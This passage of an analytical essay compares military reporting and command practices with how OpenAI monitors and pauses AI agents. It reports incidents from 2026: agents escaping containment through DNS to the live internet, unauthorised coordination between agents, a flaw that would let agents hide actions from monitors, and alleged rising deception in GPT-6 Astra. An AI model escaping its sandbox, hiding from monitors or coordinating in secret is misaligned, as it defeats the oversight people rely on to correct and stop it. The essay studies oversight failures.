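The method also tends to turn into interference. In Vietnam, van Creveld writes, a company commander in a firefight might have his battalion, brigade and division commanders circling overhead in helicopters, all wanting to talk to him. Drone video has since made this possible from another continent. In 2009 the American writer P. W. Singer described a four-star general who watched drone video for two hours and then chose the size of the bomb himself. A general who does this may understand one target very well, but he is no longer following the rest of the war. His subordinates may also start hiding things from his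 observers.

For an automated monitor, the equivalent is having a person read the raw record without waiting for the summary. Wijk and colleagues caught a program understating an agent's deception this way. Nobody can routinely read million-word transcripts, so a safety lead would have the same trouble choosing where to look.

### Checking what somebody has understood

An observer helps when relays lose facts, but not when the recipient misreads facts that arrive. To correct a misreading, someone has to find out what the recipient thinks. *Understanding Commanders' Information Needs* (Kahan, Worley and Stasz, 2000; first published in 1989), a RAND study that drew on 12 exercises at US Army division, corps and army group headquarters, described three ways in which commanders and staffs exchanged information. In "pipeline" mode the staff sent routine updates in a set order, in "alarm" mode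 they reported something exceptional, and in "tree" mode the commander asked questions and followed up on the answers.

Kahan and colleagues thought that commanders and staffs communicated largely to share an image of the battle, and they recommended making back-briefing standard practice. In a back-brief, a subordinate who has received an order explains in his own words what he is going to do and why. His superior can then correct a misunderstanding before it does harm. They based this recommendation on their observations and on what experts had told them, and did not test whether back-briefing reduced errors.

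In 2000 Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, and David Woods, who studies how people work with complex systems, published a test of how well subordinates understand what their commander wants. Battalion commanders wrote orders for a simulated operation, and 16 company commanders planned from them. The researchers then gave the company commanders situations that the orders did not cover and asked what they would do. Their decisions matched what their battalion commander wanted in only 34% of cases.

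That figure is striking, since the officers came from the same units and had the orders in front of them, but it is hard to interpret. Two competent officers may choose differently when either choice would work, and the battalion commander himself might have chosen differently a week later. The test also concerned orders sent down to subordinates, not the reports sent up to commanders, where the comprehension gap occurs. It did not compare companies that had given back-briefs with companies that had not, so it shows a need for back-briefs but not whether they work.

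There is better evidence from hospitals for a simpler version, in which the recipient repeats the message. In a 2004 study by Joan Barenfanger and colleagues, laboratory staff telephoned urgent test results and asked the people they called to repeat them. In 29 of 822 calls (3.5%), the recipient got something wrong and the caller corrected it. But repeating a message shows only whether the recipient heard the words correctly. A brigade commander could repeat "engineers on the bridge" and still wrongly assume that they are repairing it. To expose the error, someone would have to ask him what he expects to find there at noon.

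Turning the back-brief upwards this way requires a junior officer to question a senior one, which is socially awkward. It also takes time. A commander who spends ten minutes with each of five subordinates needs 50 minutes. If those subordinates then do the same with their own, and so on, the order takes two and a half hours to get down three levels. Units preparing an attack overnight often have that long, but units already under fire usually don't.

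### Asking to hear that the plan is failing

*Command Concepts* (Builder, Bankes and Nordin, 1999), another RAND study, started from the commander's idea of the battle. It defined a command concept as a vision of a coming operation that informs the commander's decisions during it. A good one covers what the enemy is trying to do, which signs would confirm or refute that, and what to do if the concept fails. A commander can keep his concept until he learns that it has failed or that there is a better one. So Builder and colleagues concluded that he must at least hear whatever "disturbs or refutes his concept", although he would probably rather hear that it is right.

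This approach would help people who relay reports but do not know what to pass on, such as a company clerk who has not heard about the noon crossing. It should also reduce the volume of messages. As an extreme case, Builder and colleagues imagined a concept so sound and so well understood by subordinates that the commander could leave before the battle began.

*Command Concepts* examined six battles. Nimitz at Midway and Douglas MacArthur at Inchon came close to its ideal. Montgomery's concept for Operation Market Garden, the airborne attack towards Arnhem in September 1944, was clear but unsound, and his command system could not correct its errors. Correct intelligence about the Germans was available, but the operation went ahead without taking account of it. Walter Bedell Smith, the chief of staff at Supreme Headquarters, later said that he had flown to Montgomery to warn him of German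 armour near Arnhem, and that Montgomery had dismissed the warning. If so, Montgomery rejected the refuting report even when a senior officer delivered it in person, a problem that Phantom and the liaison officers could not solve either.

Builder and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They made the commander, rather than his command system, responsible for being receptive to information that refutes his ideas. They also selected battles to illustrate the theory, and described the work as a preliminary search for anything in modern warfare that plainly contradicted it. Heinz Guderian's breakthrough at Sedan in 1940 fits the theory awkwardly, because he relied on doctrine and training rather than a clearly expressed concept.

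In a command system that mainly carries bad news, a commander who hears nothing is more likely to think that his concept is holding. But his subordinates may have failed to look, or may have seen a sign and not reported it because nobody had thought to list it. To show that they had looked, they would still have to report "we looked and found nothing", which brings back some of the traffic that the concept was supposed to remove.

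### Appointing someone to disagree

After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small review department, often called the devil's-advocate office, whose members write papers challenging the prevailing assessment. Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, said in 2007 that the office was staffed by experienced officers and could send its memos directly to the main decision-makers. In principle, it can therefore challenge a fixed belief and also bypass a superior who holds back a subordinate's paper, as Siman-Tov's did.

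The office did not prevent the surprise of October 2023. Israeli media later reported that, in papers written a few weeks before the attack, it had questioned the view that Hamas was deterred. The papers are not public, so it is unclear whether they described anything like a mass invasion or only warned in general terms. Either leaders ignored a specific warning, or the office missed some of what the directorate missed. Both would be failures, but one attack in 50 years cannot show how often the office improved an assessment, and no outsider has published a count.

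An official critic who has to argue against the consensus every week will disagree whether or not an attack is coming. By Bayes' rule, his disagreement alone should not change anyone's estimate of the odds of an attack, so only the content of his arguments can help. V. of Unit 8200 was free to agree with her colleagues about Hamas, so her disagreement was informative in itself.

Experiments partly support this distinction. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of laboratory studies found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing a single expert recommendation. But in 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed prompted more original thinking in a group than someone playing the part. An appointed critic can even make leaders more comfortable. James Thomson, who had worked in the Johnson White House, wrote that George Ball,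 the in-house opponent of escalation in Vietnam, regularly got a hearing, after which everyone could feel that they had considered the other side.

The office needs only a few good officers. Its main drawback may be that other analysts leave disagreement to them.

### Letting the person who sees decide

If understanding gets lost on the way up, an army can let lower-ranking commanders make the decision. Van Creveld preferred this solution, and Alberts and Hayes wanted networks to support it. At Ia Drang in Vietnam in 1965, one of the six RAND cases, Lieutenant Colonel Harold Moore was on the ground with his battalion and could see much of the fighting. In the bridge example, a company commander with the authority to seize the bridge at dawn would not need to convince anyone at brigade.

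Delegation works best when the important facts are local. A company commander may not know that brigade has found another crossing, or that a neighbouring unit is about to shell the bridge. The F-15 pilots over Iraq were closest to the Black Hawks but misidentified them, while the AWACS crew had information that would have corrected the mistake. OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026 were close to the alert, but another team had seen agents using the same message board in May.

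One way to limit the risk is to delegate the power to stop but not the power to go ahead. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they cannot fix it before the car reaches the end of the work station. The worker does not need to know the cause. A mistaken stop loses minutes of production, so the company can tolerate many. This approach suits a factory, or a test of an AI agent, much better than a battle, where a unit that halts by mistake may do so under artillery fire.

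### Fewer alarms, ranked

Decisions also improve if people receive fewer alarms and can tell which ones matter. In 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms. British industry guidance published five years later recommended that an operator receive no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, and that only about 5% of alarms have the highest priority.

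Boston Medical Center tested such a change for six weeks on one ward. It reset the heart monitors so that some warnings became silent messages and the more serious ones became alarms that nurses had to answer. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and the hospital found no harm to patients from missed events. Six weeks is too short, however, to rule out a rare disaster.

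In a 2009 study, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One ranked its warnings by severity and the other displayed them all in the same way. Doctors at the first hospital accepted all of the most severe warnings, which its software did not allow them to override, while doctors at the second accepted 34%. Doctors at the first hospital were free to dismiss moderately severe warnings, but they still accepted 29% of them, compared with 10% at the second.

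Ranking moves part of the judgement from the person on duty to the designer, who makes it months before the event. If the designer ranks a dangerous event low, the person on duty may never look at it. Hospitals and refineries also know most of their dangers in advance, so ranking is easier for them than for a company testing a new AI model.

### Pausing before anyone understands

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule that calls for action on an alert even if no one understands it yet. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

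On 27 June the test kept running because nobody had made a convincing case for stopping it. Under the new rule, it would have stopped unless somebody could show that the alert was false. The rule could prevent harm when people misread the situation or when nobody wants to make the decision, provided that a monitor raises a sufficiently severe alert. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. The company estimates that the current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, but nobody outside it has published a check of that estimate.

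Responders can misjudge what counts as a "false positive". The June responders, for example, might have called their alert false because the agents were there to hack. OpenAI is drafting a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Under such a list, staff would have had to escalate the June finding whatever its explanation. The company is also working out who may pause a run and who may approve restarting it.

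Pausing on doubt is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is true, multiplied by the loss a pause would prevent, exceeds the cost of the pause. If a pause costs $200,000 and would prevent a $20 million breach, the company should pause whenever the chance is above 1%. But if 50 severe alerts arrive each week and staff can clear only 45 in time, five runs will stop every week, and researchers with deadlines will want the threshold for a severe alert raised. OpenAI has not published the real numbers. It estimates that the monitoring itself takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*.

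### The rule's first public test

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify a person from biographical clues, with access only to a stored copy of the web. It found that it could still reach the live internet through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory computers use to look up internet addresses. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* gives the times from OpenAI's incident report. The third row adds when the half-hour allowed by the August rule would have ended.

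| Time | Event | Since the first outside answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 a.m. | An outside chatbot answers the agent | – |
| 10:02 | The monitor raises an alert of the highest priority, and a person acknowledges it within three minutes | 12 minutes |
| 10:32 | The 30 minutes run out | 42 minutes |
| 12:34 p.m. | A person stops the run | 2 hours 44 minutes |

Detection worked well, whereas in July agents had been on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI's first alert about the new activity. Pausing did not work, and the run continued about two hours past the limit. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown failed to happen. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that this led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped at all.

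Staff may have expected the system to stop anything dangerous and concluded that because the run was still going, it could continue. That would be automation bias, with staff relying on the absence of a shutdown rather than the absence of an alarm. The published details do not establish this, and staff might instead have been unsure who had the authority. In either case, a person had the correct alert within minutes, and the process failed between receiving the report and acting on it, the last of the five points in the bridge example. The 30-minute rule had existed for less than a month, and OpenAI had said in August that it was still working out who could make such decisions.

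The harm was small. The agent sent the chatbot 18 more questions and never identified the person. But the incident contradicted OpenAI's safety case (its argument that the training was safe), which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would catch it if it did. CircleID reports that a later review found other cases of outside access through DNS that had not received the expected severity rating. If a rule sets a deadline only for the most severe alerts, an alert ranked too low does not trigger it.

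OpenAI still responded faster than in July, when it took five and a half hours to stop the tests after the alert. The UK's AI Security Institute did better in a similar case on 28 July, when its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers by an OpenAI model under evaluation. OpenAI reports that the institute contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. The institute had less to lose by stopping because it was running someone else's model, but a single case on each side does not show that this explains the faster response.

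OpenAI then paused all tool-using work with its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the work resumed on 1 October, after changes to OpenAI's monitoring and shutdown systems. During the pause, OpenAI had instructed teams of AI agents to try to break out of the research environment, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult route.

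Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, had found a weakness of that kind in a pilot review earlier in the year, and they disclosed the results on 22 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. If an agent can hide from the monitor, no page goes out and the 30-minute rule has no effect.

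It is also uncertain how much outsiders will be able to check. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures, and that changes had made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, less auditable and more prone to deception. The letter does not prove these allegations. If Astra's reasoning has become harder to audit, the monitors that read it may also have become less reliable since OpenAI estimated how early they would have raised the alarm in July.
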